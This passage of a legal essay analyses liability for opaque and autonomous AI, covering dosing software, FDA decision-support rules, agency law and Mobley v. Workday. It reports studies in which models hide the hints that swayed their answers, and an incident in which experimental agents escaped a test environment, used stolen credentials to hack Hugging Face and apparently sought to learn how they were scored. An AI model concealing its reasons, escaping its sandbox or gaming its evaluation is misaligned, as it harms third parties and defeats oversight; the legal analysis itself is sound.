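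Testers can measure an opaque system's failure rate because it concerns only inputs and outputs, not the steps between them. As Lerch explains, programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a rule-based program is correct. They cannot do this for a neural network, but they can test it.

Suppose pharmacists run 2,000 past cases through the dosing system and compare each recommended dose with the range that specialists consider safe. The system recommends an overdose in 30 cases, or 1.5%, and allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 1% and 2%. They then run the same cases through a version that caps the dose, and it recommends an overdose in six. (These figures are invented.) The patient now has evidence of a dangerous design and of a safer alternative, even though nobody has explained how the system chose any dose.

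A low average error rate can still mask a higher rate in a small group of patients. If a test of n cases produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So if only 60 of the 2,000 patients had failing kidneys and the system dosed all 60 correctly, it might still overdose one such patient in 20. Testing the system on more patients with failing kidneys would address this, and again requires no explanation of how the system works.

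Evans and Pasquale suggest that the same software trained on better data could be another alternative design. They treat the choice of training data as a design decision, so a patient from a group that the data underrepresented can argue that the developer should have used a more representative set. A better dataset is nearly always imaginable, so the dispute will be over whether using it would have been reasonable, given the cost, the delay and the availability of the data. To make the argument, the patient has to know what data the developer used, and the obstacle to finding out is secrecy more than inscrutability.

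Lerch points out that opacity could help the defendant. A known bug in a hand-written rule usually costs very little to fix, so the product will almost always fail a risk-utility test. A learned model has no single line to fix. The developer can only test and train it more, and a court may accept that some failures will remain. Two dosing systems could then cause the same overdose, and only the developer of the hand-written one would be liable. Lerch would accept approximate methods only where an exact solution is too expensive or impractical to compute. For many drugs a published dosing formula already exists, so on that view the developer of an opaque system should have to show that it improves on the formula.

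Causation involves two questions. The first is whether the dose caused the haemorrhage, since blood thinners can cause bleeding even at the right dose. If, to invent figures again, 1 in 100 such patients bleeds on the correct dose and 4 in 100 on the triple dose, the overdose accounts for three out of four haemorrhages among the overdosed. This is a question of pharmacology and doesn't involve the neural network. The second question is whether the defect caused the dose. Engineers can answer it by entering the patient's record into the original system and into the version with a ceiling. If only the original returns the triple dose, they have shown that the defect caused it. This test requires the developer to have kept the old version and the hospital to have kept the inputs. If the system's answers are partly random, the engineers would have to run each version many times and compare how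 often each fails.

Opacity does the most harm when a user, such as a nurse at the bedside, has to catch an error before it hurts someone. Even then, the user can sometimes catch the error without understanding the system. In an example from Wood and Rebera, an opaque security system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard can see from the video that there is no weapon without knowing why the system was wrong. Likewise, a nurse who knows the normal range can reject a dose far above it. It is harder to catch a dose that would be normal for most patients but is three times too high for this one. The nurse has to see that the system left out the patient's kidney result, which an error rate measured last year would not show.

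### The clinical decision software rule

The US Congress addressed this problem in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software companies wanted to know how much of their software that covered. Under the Act, clinical decision support software, which helps professionals to diagnose or treat patients, is not a device if its intended purpose meets all four of these conditions:

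1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
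4. It enables the professional to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

FDA's current reading is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), legally nonbinding guidance that replaced a 2022 version. An article in the National Law Review reports that the new text, issued on January 6, stopped automatically failing software for urgent decisions under the third condition, except in one passage, perhaps by oversight. FDA reissued the guidance on January 29 to delete leftover references to urgency. Urgency now counts under the fourth condition, as Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the agency.

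To meet the fourth condition, FDA (2026) recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also give the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The agency considers how automated the software is and how quickly the professional must act, because people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, especially when rushed.

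Most of these recommendations deal with secrecy and lack of expertise. FDA lists machine learning among the methods that a developer may describe, and it does not ask anyone to account for every weight in a network. One of its examples is a tool, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The tool is a device because its developer did not adequately disclose the inputs, gave too little detail about the datasets, and did not tell the professional which key variables had influenced the recommendation. Better documentation could fix the first two problems, but it may not fix the third if the tool is a neural network, because the developer may not know which variables mattered.

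The four versions of the dosing system would probably fare as follows, assuming they use separate laboratory results and the dose is not urgent.

| | Does it only advise the professional? | Can the professional review the basis? | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checkable adviser** | Yes, if it offers options | Yes | Not a device |
| **Opaque adviser** | Yes, if it offers options | No, if it shows only a number | Device |
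| **Checkable controller** | No, it sets the pump | Not before it acts | Device |
| **Opaque controller** | No, it sets the pump | No | Device |

The condition about options matters because FDA considers a specific treatment instruction to be more than a recommendation. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. Software whose advice can be checked but that specifies a single dose might therefore legally be a device, even if FDA chooses not to enforce those rules.

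Opacity decides the category only for the advisers. Both controllers are devices because they act, even though one's calculation can be checked. The checkable adviser would also be a device if the decision were urgent or if it used a continuous stream of sensor readings, which FDA treats as a pattern under the first condition. In FDA's examples, software that warns of low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, is not a device. Software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote is a device because its output is specific and the decision is urgent.

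### From medical device to product

Evans and Pasquale argue that this classification should carry over into tort law, so that opacity would bring software into product law. Congress gave FDA power over products and left health care services mostly to the states. When FDA regulates software as a device, it has therefore decided that the software is a product. A state court hearing an injury claim could disagree, but it would in effect be finding that FDA had exceeded its powers, and courts usually defer to the agency's technical judgments.

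They also explain why Congress might have drawn the line there. Hospitals, licensing boards and the profession can supervise how clinicians use a recommendation when clinicians can understand and challenge it. Otherwise that supervision fails, and someone has to check the software itself. This is a better reason for the line than opacity alone, because it identifies the safeguard that is lost when software is opaque.

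The inference from device to product is plausible, but a state court could accept FDA's authority over the software and still find that it does not meet the state's own definition of a product. Since Evans and Pasquale wrote, the Supreme Court has told federal courts to stop deferring to agencies about what ambiguous statutes mean (*Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, 2024), although an agency's scientific findings still carry weight. Device status can also defeat a patient's claim, because federal approval of the highest-risk devices can block lawsuits under state law. Evans and Pasquale expect this to be uncommon for software.

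Software that falls outside FDA's definition of a device is not automatically a service. Jeppesen's aviation charts were products even though FDA did not regulate them. Evans and Pasquale expect developers to claim that such software is a service. A developer might label its software "not intended for use without independent review by a healthcare professional", use that label to avoid FDA regulation, and then blame any doctor who relied on the output.

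They would hold the developer to its label. A developer that promised reviewable software has stated its intended design, so software that clinicians cannot review has a manufacturing defect. The patient's lawyer could ask the doctor on the witness stand how the software reached its recommendation. If the doctor cannot say, the patient has proved the defect without showing that anyone was careless.

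This is ingenious, but the patient would still have to prove that the doctor would have read a proper explanation and caught the error. The test is also too easy to pass, because much current software can produce fluent reasons for any answer, and the doctor could simply repeat them in court.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Language models can write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before or alongside an answer. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents this as a path from the prompt through the stated reasoning to the answer, P → C → A. If the model can also go straight from prompt to answer, P → A, the stated reasoning may have played no part in producing the answer. One test is to change something the reasoning relies on and see whether the answer changes.

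In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025 that their developers have since replaced. They gave each model 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They then blanked out the points in each question that the model's reasoning relied on, one at a time. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. In another test, they added a hint naming a wrong option. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time.

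Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar removal test on six mostly smaller models and 150 questions. Only 23.3% of the clinical concepts that the models cited changed the answer when removed. On a question about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini cited both. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the references to the baby's facial features did not. Cited concepts changed the answer less often when the original answer was correct (21%) than when it was incorrect (40%).

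Bolla and colleagues suggest that this last result arises because models reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards, but it could also arise because easy questions often contain several clues that point to the same answer. A model, or a doctor, can use all of them and still answer correctly when one is removed. Bolla and colleagues' own data fit this reading, since cited concepts mattered more on harder questions. Removal tests show whether a reason was necessary, but a model can use a reason that wasn't. The hint results are harder to dismiss, because the researchers know what changed the answer and can see that the explanation left it out.

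The results of hint tests also depend on the model and on which text people read. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A simple keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but in only 28.6% of the final answers. The exact figures depend on the counting method. In Young's earlier work on the same cases, three ways of classifying the responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

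The difference between notes and answers matters for the clinical software rule. A hospital might buy a dosing system built on such a model and show its nurses only the final answer. The notes might show that the model had copied yesterday's dose from the chart, while the answer cited kidney function. The model's reasoning would then be hidden from the nurse but not inscrutable, and a regulator could require the developer to display the notes. However, FDA's four recommendations do not include testing whether the displayed reasons influenced the result.

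An unfaithful explanation can still be useful to someone who checks it. If the system writes that a patient's kidney function calls for half the usual dose, a pharmacist can look up the kidney result and the drug's label and confirm that half is right. The pharmacist doesn't need to know how the model found the answer, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone thought of it. The explanation becomes dangerous when the pharmacist finds it plausible and doesn't check it. So the research undermines the fourth condition if a convincing paragraph is enough to satisfy it, but not if the condition requires enough evidence for the professional to reach the answer independently.

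### Human opacity and changing science

The case for treating opaque systems more strictly is that the patient cannot investigate them, the nurse cannot correct them, and only the developer can test them at scale. But doctors are opaque too. Wood and Rebera argue that expert judgment often cannot be reduced to rules, and that an experienced person sees what a situation requires without working through a procedure. They write mainly about soldiers and regard this as a strength that can help people use opaque machines responsibly. It also means that an expert may be unable to explain how they reached a decision, and the reasons in a doctor's notes, like a chatbot's, may have been produced after the fact. Courts in negligence cases judge the doctor's conduct and have never needed access to the doctor's thought process.

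Buiten and colleagues point out that AI systems approach problems differently from people, which can make their errors harder for people to predict. A colleague has some idea of when a tired doctor is likely to make a mistake, but no one might guess that a dosing system fails only when a kidney result arrives in an unusual format. A flawed model can also repeat its mistake in every hospital that uses it, while a doctor treats one patient at a time.

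In court, though, an AI system can be easier to examine than a doctor. Engineers can run a model on the same patient's data 10,000 times, changing one value each time. Nobody can do that with a doctor, who remembers the case and knows that a lawsuit depends on the answer. With access to the system, a patient's expert might learn more about why it chose a dose than any lawyer could by cross-examining a physician. In many cases, therefore, secrecy is a bigger obstacle than inscrutability, and moving the system to another legal category would not by itself give the expert access.

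The science is also changing. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were significantly more likely than other models to disclose the cues that influenced them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which stated reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to solve the problem, but also research in which models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to be consistent with themselves and proposes using tests of faithfulness as training targets. In December 2025 Anthropic published work on training language models to answer questions about their own internal activity. Other researchers have become less interested in fully explaining how models work. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda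 described his team's shift to methods they can test on practical safety problems in today's models.

A category based on inscrutability would therefore be unstable. If someone invented a reliable way to trace the opaque adviser's doses next year, the same software, giving the same doses, could stop being a device. The category could also change in the other direction. Young found that training methods predicted faithfulness better than model size did, so an update that made the system more accurate might make its explanations less faithful. A court could fix the category at the date of sale, but then two hospitals that bought the same system a year apart could come under different rules.

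Such a change would make some sense for FDA, because clinicians who can check the doses can take over part of the supervision. It is harder to justify to two patients who received the same overdose from the same software, one before the discovery and one after. The discovery would have made the second patient's case easier to prove, but it might also have removed the device status that supported a product claim.

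## Treating an AI system like an agent

Proposals to treat AI systems like agents rely much more on autonomy than on opacity, and they involve three different rules. A court could attribute what the system does to whoever uses it, as it attributes an employee's acts to the employer. It could judge the system's conduct by a standard made for people, such as the care of a competent pharmacist. Or a legislature could make the system a legal person that pays for harm out of its own assets. A country could adopt one of these rules without the others. For example, it could attribute everything a hospital's software does to the hospital without giving the software any assets, or hold the software to a pharmacist's standard and make the developer pay for the harm.

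| Proposal | What triggers it | Who pays | What autonomy contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attribution** | Someone uses the system for a task, and it does something for which a human agent's principal would have to answer | The principal, usually the deployer | The reason for comparing the system to an employee instead of a tool |
| **Human standard of conduct** | The system does a job that a person would otherwise do | The developer or the deployer, depending on the version | A decision for the court to judge, since no person made one |
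| **Legal personality** | A statute or public register grants the status | The system, from its own fund or insurance | The usual test for which systems qualify |

### The Restatement's view of programs

In American law, a computer program cannot be an agent. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), agency arises when one person agrees that another person will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. A program is not a person and cannot consent. The Restatement treats programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. Under its commentary, a malfunction has the same legal consequences as the failure of any other tool, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated it. On this view, a program's legal status does not depend on how many steps it takes by itself.

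In contract law, the tool theory already makes users responsible for nearly everything. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. The statute binds the people who set these programs running and does not require the programs to have authority or understanding, even though it calls them agents.

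In tort law, a victim can recover less if an AI system is treated as a tool than if it is treated like an employee. If the brakes on a well-maintained delivery van fail without warning, the company that owns the van usually owes the victim nothing for negligence. If the van's driver carelessly hits someone, the company has to pay, even if it chose and trained the driver well. Similarly, a careful hospital whose dosing system fails would usually owe nothing for negligence if the system is treated as a tool, but would be liable if the system is treated like an employee. Attributing the system's conduct to the hospital would therefore change the outcome mainly in tort, and mainly when the hospital itself has taken care.

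Agency law would also protect the user by limiting liability for acts outside the scope of the agent's job and for the acts of independent contractors. A hospital might argue that an AI agent exceeded its authority, which it cannot argue about a syringe. The more independently a system works, the more it resembles a contractor, so autonomy can be a reason against attributing the system's acts to the user as well as a reason for it.

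*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how a company might use such an argument. After a death in his family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. The airline's written policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions. The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

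The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website, like a static page, rather than as an employee, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. Formally, that is fault liability. But the tribunal had little evidence of how the airline had tested or supervised the chatbot, and it inferred carelessness largely from the wrong answer itself. In practice, Moffatt got almost what vicarious liability would have given him. Air Canada had also deployed its chatbot to describe the airline's own fares, which distinguishes the case from the Hangzhou case, in which the court refused to hold a company to its chatbot's promise.

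### Who the agent is in *Mobley v. Workday*

In the main American ruling on agency and AI decisions, the alleged agent is a company, not a program. Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and every one rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. He sued Workday for discrimination instead of the employers. The federal discrimination statutes apply to employers, but they define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer, so Mobley argued that Workday was the employers' agent.

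Judge Rita Lin of the United States District Court for the Northern District of California allowed that theory to proceed in July 2024 in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Her wording sometimes blurs the line between the company and its software, since she describes employers as delegating the rejection of candidates to Workday in one passage and to Workday's tools in another. But she concludes that Workday itself qualifies as the agent, because its tools allegedly carry out a function that employers traditionally perform.

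This is nearly the reverse of vicarious liability, because in *Mobley* the agent itself must answer because it is an agent. Lin illustrated the need for such a rule with a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically black colleges and does not tell the employers that use it. The employers would have no discriminatory intent, so if the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Her reasoning would support a claim against the developer of the hospital's dosing system, but not a claim that the hospital must pay for everything the system does.

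Whether Workday was an agent depended heavily on the software's part in the decisions. Lin contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by date of birth before discarding everyone over 40. The spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire, so its vendor is not an agent. Neither is the company whose email service delivers the rejections. Workday's tools allegedly did more than apply the employer's criteria "in a rote way", by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

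Lin gave no weight to whether software or a person performs a function that an employer has handed over. She relied on *Spirt* (1982), in which an outside administrator was liable as an agent for calculating pensions from mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women. Under Workday's argument, she wrote, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same calculation.

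Autonomy therefore served as evidence that the employers had delegated a decision. Little autonomy was required, since the software only ranked and screened candidates before interviews. Opacity played no part in the judge's reasoning. Workday would presumably have been just as much an agent if it had rejected people using its own published points formula.

Lin also treated control differently from the Restatement of Agency, which requires that the principal have a right to control the agent. Workday had cited an earlier decision that individual supervisors are not liable as agents of their employer, partly because employers can easily discipline them. She replied that the employers using Workday were not alleged to have tight control over it or its tools, so making Workday liable would not simply duplicate their liability. Her reasoning makes sense for statutes meant to leave no gap in protection.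 In an ordinary injury claim, a court could instead treat the same lack of control as a reason to classify the vendor as an independent contractor.

Like the *Garcia* decision, this ruling came on a motion to dismiss, before the court considered any evidence. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools to discriminate. She let the disparate impact claims proceed. For those, Mobley must show that a specific practice causes a significant disparity between groups, but he does not have to show intent.

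In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective for the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains that this let Mobley notify other applicants and invite them to join. More than 15,000 have since done so. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, Workday argued in January 2026 that the age statute does not protect job applicants against disparate impact, but the age claim was still pending that November. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed In Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Workday had objected that the state's law did not cover people outside California who applied for jobs outside the state.

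On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse permission for further class claims, which it says could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants report the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday was anyone's agent or whether its software discriminated.

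One of Workday's arguments affects any rule based on autonomy. Workday says that each customer chooses which features to use and how to configure them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court could judge agency only job by job. If so, Workday might be the agent of an employer that automatically rejects every low-scoring applicant, but not of one whose recruiters read every application and only glance at the score, even if both use identical software. Lin's test may well require this job-by-job judgment, because it is based on what function the employer handed over, and that depends on how the employer uses the tool.

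### What counts as a wrong by software

Mobley did not have to prove carelessness because he claimed disparate impact, but most injured people would. Vicarious liability requires a tort by the agent, which for most accidents means negligence, so the overdosed patient would have to show that the system was careless in setting the dose. Software cannot be careless in the ordinary sense, because it owes no duties and cannot pay or fail to pay attention, so a court would need a standard other than the reasonable person.

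The obvious substitute is the person whose job the software does. Ayres and Balkin defend this in general terms, arguing that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. If a company uses AI to do the work of a fiduciary, someone who must put a client's interests first, it owes the client the same high standard of care. Ayres and Balkin argue that the lack of a human mind is no obstacle, because negligence law already compares defendants' behaviour with that of a reasonable person, regardless of what they were thinking. Where a rule requires intent, they would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The law sometimes considers what human defendants were thinking in order to protect their liberty, for instance so that fear of lawsuits does not silence honest speakers, but programs have no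 liberty to protect.

A human standard is hard to apply to software that makes fewer mistakes than people, but different ones. Suppose pharmacists cause 50 serious overdoses in every 100,000 prescriptions and a hospital's dosing system causes 10. Eight of those 10 are mistakes no competent pharmacist would make, such as missing a kidney result because the laboratory wrote the date in an unusual format. If a court judges each dose separately, the hospital pays for eight careless overdoses, even though using the system prevented 40. If the court judges the system's overall record instead, none of the 10 patients receives compensation, because the system is safer than a pharmacist.

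Courts judge people one act at a time, so a surgeon with an excellent record is still liable for one careless operation. Applying the same rule to software would not be especially harsh on the hospital, because without the software it would have paid for its pharmacists' careless errors, and there would probably have been more of them. But patients would be compensated only for strange errors, because the two overdoses that a competent pharmacist might also have caused would not count as wrongs.

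Ryan Abbott, an American law professor, proposed a different use of the comparison in "The Reasonable Computer" (2018). If a supplier can show that its autonomous system is safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would apply negligence instead of strict product liability. The court would ask whether the computer's act was careless, without examining its design. Abbott wants to encourage automation where it reduces accidents. Once it is practical and safer to use a computer than a person, computers would become the standard of care, and a person who did the job worse than a reasonable computer could be liable.

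Under this proposal, the supplier pays instead of the user, and autonomous systems fall outside product law, which benefits the supplier. The benefit is smaller than it looks, because American courts already judge most designs by a test close to negligence. It would matter mainly for plain malfunctions, where liability is still strict, and patients injured by the safest systems would then have the weakest claims. Abbott suggests that courts could base the standard for a reasonable computer on the customary, average or safest technology in the industry. But comparing one dosing system with a safer one is very nearly what a court does when it looks for a reasonable alternative design, so a test that starts with the computer's act ends up assessing its design.

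In Ayres and Balkin's main example, someone asks a language model to list a man's crimes, and it invents some. They compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, because the law expects journalists to investigate before publishing, which a language model does not do. Its designers should have chosen training data carefully, tested the model, and added filters and warnings. A person who publishes the invented crimes is liable under ordinary defamation law and should have checked them first.

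This seems sensible, but nobody in the example judges the model's own conduct. The human standard applies to the human publisher, and the designer faces a product-style test. Ayres and Balkin describe three ways principals can be liable. Two are ordinary fault, namely training or supervising a program carelessly and hosting a program that creates foreseeable risks for others. Only the third, liability for what an agent does on the principal's behalf, resembles an employer's liability. They end by recommending that the law look at the people and companies behind AI and not at its "independent agency", so the AI's own agency plays little part in their account.

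Two 2026 articles by Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang respond to the problem in different ways. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* argues that modern systems behave partly at random, change as users interact with them, and adapt to new contexts. A user might choose the topic for a research assistant of this kind, for example, but the assistant might decide by itself which sources to trust and what its report should emphasise. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that nobody can reliably separate the human's contribution from the machine's. In tort, they would therefore stop trying to determine who caused what and use strict liability or no-fault compensation, organised by enterprise or by sector. The patient would then not have to prove that the software did wrong, so the lack of a standard for its conduct would not matter. But this scheme is no longer vicarious liability, and it does not need the comparison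 with an agent.

In *Operational Agency* (2026), Mukherjee and Chang try to keep fault and make it easier to prove. Their example is a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system launches several other AI agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material that the user never mentioned. A court cannot sue the agents, and the user gave an innocent instruction. Mukherjee and Chang would have the court examine three observable characteristics of the system:

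- its pursuit of goals, as a stand-in for intent
- its ability to predict what its actions will lead to, as a stand-in for foresight
- its built-in safeguards, as a stand-in for care

The court would then place these on a diagram of causes and use it to divide responsibility among the developer, anyone who later adjusted the model, the deployer and the user.

The first two measures could help with claims that require knowledge or intent. If engineers can show that the system predicted that a website would forbid copying and copied it anyway, that is better evidence than anything in the user's instruction. The third is less convincing as a test of the system's own conduct, because the developer built or omitted the safeguards. There is also some tension between the two articles, because a diagram will not help if human and machine contributions are impossible to separate. But courts do not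 need a perfect separation. They routinely divide responsibility between two drivers without knowing exactly how much each contributed to the crash.

Blycha and colleagues offer a simpler reply to the claim that autonomy breaks the link between a user and the harm. It relies on the same broad view of foreseeability as the *Garcia* ruling. In publicly known incidents, AI agents have exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions, so a deployer knows, or should know, about that kind of harm. The unpredictability of a particular agent is part of the risk. This reply applies only to fault liability, so it does not help someone injured by a deployer that took every reasonable precaution.

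The problem of setting a standard is much smaller when the law defines a wrong without reference to care. A court could tell fairly easily whether an AI agent had complied with such a law, for example whether a driverless car ran a red light or whether a screening tool rejects older applicants at a higher rate. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to become increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them, and argue that developers should design them to obey human laws. Vicarious liability for AI would work best where the law doesn't depend on care, and worst for the ordinary professional mistakes that make up most of the hospital's risk.

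### Electronic persons

Legal personality would remove the need to find a principal by making the system itself liable. In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating "electronic persons" that would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The proposal was based entirely on autonomy, and the resolution did not suggest that robots had earned rights. It discussed the status alongside compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

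The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, objected in 2017 that the status would create moral hazard, because people would take less care if the robot bore the liability. In an open letter of April 2018, more than 150 specialists in AI, law and ethics argued that the idea was based on an overestimate of what even advanced robots could do. They also argued that a robot cannot be a legal person in the way a company is, because a company has people who represent and direct it. An expert group advising the Commission found in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes, and in 2020 the Parliament itself took the same view. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against AI personhood, as Mukherjee and Chang note in *Operational Agency*.

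A claim against an AI system is worth only as much as the system's assets, which someone else has to provide. Suppose that the dosing system is a legal person with a $1 million fund provided by its developer, and the patient's haemorrhage causes $3 million of harm. If the patient can sue only the system, $2 million of the harm goes uncompensated, and the developer loses no more than the $1 million it put in the fund. If the patient can also sue the developer and the hospital for the rest, the court still has to answer the questions about their liability that legal personality was supposed to settle. A legislature could require a larger fund or full insurance, but it could also require the developer to carry insurance without making the software a legal person.

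Mukherjee and Chang describe an ancient version of such a fund. Roman law did not treat slaves as legal persons, but a master could give a slave money or property to manage, called a *peculium*. If the slave traded on the master's direct orders, the master was fully liable to the people who dealt with the slave. If the transaction only concerned the managed property, the master was liable only up to the fund's value. This rule was tolerable for merchants because they could ask about the fund before extending credit, but a hospital patient has not chosen to do business with the dosing system and cannot negotiate for a larger fund.

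The history of other nonhuman legal persons is also discouraging. In an abstract partly reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that corporations, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers have all acted through human officeholders, who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent, by contrast, acts in practice but has no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human holds the responsible position. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. If legislators added a human officeholder to make an electronic person answerable, they might as well impose the duty on that human directly.

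Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reach a similar conclusion by separating three questions. Status is whether something is a legal person, attribution is whose conduct its acts legally count as, and governance is how it is regulated and insured. They argue that attribution can achieve what people want from legal personhood without giving AI systems any rights or moral standing, and they list factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional. The law firm Jones Walker notes that under this approach the conduct could be attributed to the developer, the deployer, a company that integrates the system into something else, or the user.

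Legal personality would at least have produced one defendant instead of that long list. Blycha and colleagues would identify those responsible in advance, by registering each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified people or companies. A hospital patient could then look up who is responsible for the dosing system, much as a pedestrian can trace a car through its number plate. Registration does not determine how to divide liability between the hospital and the developer when the register names both.

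### The attack on Hugging Face

Choosing the principal is easy when one company both builds and runs the agents. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. No customer had deployed them, and no one at OpenAI had told them to attack anybody, which makes this one of the strongest recorded examples of autonomy.

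California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the company's own conduct, without treating its models as agents in the legal sense. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It alleges that the company deliberately left out or removed protections during experiments, missed signs for weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the two-and-a-half-day attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

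OpenAI has said that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Even if the first point is true, it may not be much of a defence, because if every laboratory knows that its agents sometimes escape, they can all foresee the risk. OpenAI could not blame the agents either, because California law bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

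Product liability fits the attack poorly. Hugging Face had bought nothing, and the models were experimental versions that OpenAI had not put on the market. OpenAI was not performing a service for anyone either. The remaining basis for liability is the company's own fault. If Bonta can prove the allegations, that fault is substantial, and attributing the agents' acts to OpenAI would add almost nothing.

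Vicarious liability would add something to negligence if the developer had been careful. A laboratory might have excellent isolation and constant monitoring, yet its agents could escape through a flaw that no expert knew about and cause $10 million of damage before anyone could stop them. Under negligence, the victim would bear the loss. Under vicarious liability, the laboratory would pay, as a delivery company does when its well-trained driver is careless once. The victim also would not have to investigate the laboratory's internal procedures, which it cannot see and the laboratory may not want to disclose. Bonta complains in the lawsuit that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

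The victim would still have to show that the agents committed a wrong. By the human standard, a person who used stolen credentials to enter another company's servers would clearly have committed a tort and probably a crime. Many of the relevant rules require the intruder to act intentionally, and Ayres and Balkin's presumption of intent, or evidence of the agents' goals, would help establish intent.

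It is harder to say whether the agents were acting within the scope of their job. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored. OpenAI could argue that this was not part of the assigned work, and compare the agents to an employee who burgles another office for personal reasons. The victim would reply that the agents were trying to do well on a test OpenAI had set them, and that an employee who does assigned work by forbidden means is still acting within the scope of the job. The victim's argument seems stronger, since the agents had no private life outside the job. But if software never has purposes of its own, everything it does is within scope, and the developer is strictly liable for any wrong its agents commit.

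Making the agents legal persons would help the victim least. Hugging Face would have had to sue the hundreds of agents that took part, and OpenAI could switch off, copy or replace any of them at will. Many probably existed only for the length of a test, and none owned anything that OpenAI had not given it.

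## Laws that fix the category and adjust fault or proof

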